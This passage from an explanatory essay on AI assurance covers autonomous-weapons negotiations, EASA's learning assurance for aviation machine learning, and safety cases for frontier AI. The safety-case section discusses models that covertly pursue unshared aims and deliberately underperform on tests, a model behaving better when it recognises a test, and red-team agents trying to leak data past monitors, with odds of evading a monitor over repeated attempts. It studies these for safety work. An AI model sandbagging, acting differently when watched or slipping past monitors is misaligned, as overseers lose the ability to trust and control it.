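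In November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and decisions under the convention need consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the outcome, wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. No treaty yet deals specifically with these weapons, but Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian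 law applies to them.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators can't rely only on testing a system from the outside. Their usual target is that a failure that could destroy a large aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years in the air. Engineers therefore also have to show that their development process finds and removes errors.

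For conventional software, they trace each line of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called **learning assurance**. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. For a camera system that recognises runways, the main steps would be roughly these:

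1. Define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the range of altitudes, light and weather.
2. Show that the data are complete and representative of those conditions, and keep the test data separate.
3. Train the model, then show that it performs well on new data and that small changes in the image don't upset it.
4. Verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's own hardware.

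The system should also monitor in service whether its inputs stay within the defined conditions. Learning assurance is therefore mostly about predictability, but it requires evidence of how the model was developed as well as how it performs. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu can provide some of the evidence of robustness.

EASA treats explainability separately and distinguishes two audiences for it. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough information, including recorded data, to analyse the system during development or after an incident. Pilots and controllers need relevant information at the right time and in the right amount. An investigator may have months to study an output that a pilot had five seconds to act on, so one explanation is unlikely to serve both.

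EASA accepts that developers may not be able to understand a model's inner workings well enough. They must then reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as an independent monitor or a conventional backup. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for more formal specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI. EASA's approach is more demanding than the AI Act's in asking for evidence about the learning process, and more realistic than a general demand for explanations.

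### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced AI models can't define their models' operating conditions as precisely as those of a runway camera. Some researchers want them to write **safety cases** instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar report before release, in which the developer justifies its judgement that a model's most serious risks are acceptable.

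The simplest argument is that the model can't cause the harm. The evidence is tests in which experts try hard to get the model to do something dangerous and fail. This works well for weak models. *Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) considers a stronger model that covertly pursues aims its developers don't share and might deliberately underperform on these tests.

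Internal analysis can help check whether test results are misleading. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The ordinary results had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. But this method can't rule out relevant representations that the researchers missed, so it is more useful for challenging a safety case than for completing one.

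A third kind of argument assumes that the model may be trying to cause harm and relies on monitoring to stop it. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers an AI agent that might leak sensitive data from the company where it is used. A "red team" builds versions of the agent that try to leak data in a realistic test environment. The case depends on three claims: the red team drew out the model's full capabilities, the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developers have extrapolated cautiously from the test results to the probability of a leak. The last claim is a forecast that requires no explanation of the agent's goals or reasoning.

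A monitor that does well in such a test can still miss an agent that tries repeatedly. Suppose the red team's agent gets past the monitor in 5 of 100 attempts. If the real agent makes 20 independent attempts before anyone responds to an alert, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A test of 100 attempts also can't confidently rule out a true rate of 10%, which would raise that chance to 88%. The value of monitoring therefore depends on how people respond to alerts, as OpenAI found when staff let an evaluation continue after an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

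Safety cases can combine all three kinds of evidence, but these are not always independent. A model that recognises tests might do well on the ability tests and also behave safely for the red team. Treating the two results as independent would then overstate the evidence. Internal analysis would be most useful for checking the assumption behind both, that the model acts the same way when it is not being tested.

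The table shows which aim best serves each goal. One of the goals is choosing between systems. Developers often have to do this, but these rules mostly don't cover it because their criteria apply to each system separately.

| Assurance goal | Aim that serves it best | What that aim can't supply | Rule or practice that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Predictability | A judgment that the system's aims and restraints are acceptable | Weapon reviews, where good test results leave doubts about the reasons behind them |
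| Liability | Predictability for foreseeability, explanation for the cause | Proof of cause from a forecast, or proof of foreseeability from an explanation | The presumptions and the defence in the Product Liability Directive |
| Control | Predictability | The power to intervene, and enough time to use it | Article 14 of the AI Act, and limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration |
| Alignment | Predictability of effects on the user, with interpretability as a check | A decision about whose wishes or interests should count | Safety cases that consider whether a model shares its developers' aims |
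| Safety | Predictability | Warning of harms outside the tested conditions | EASA's learning assurance, with monitoring and backups |
| Contesting a decision | Explanation | Assurance that the system is usually right | C-203/22, Regulation B and Article 86 of the AI Act |
| Finding and repairing faults | Explanation and interpretability | Evidence that the repair works in use | EASA's requirements for developers and accident investigators |
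| Detecting hidden aims | Interpretability, alongside tests and training data | Proof that no hidden aim remains | The audit by Marks and colleagues, and the analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Choosing between systems | Meta-learning | Assurance that the best option is good enough | Routers such as Switchcraft that can decline a request |
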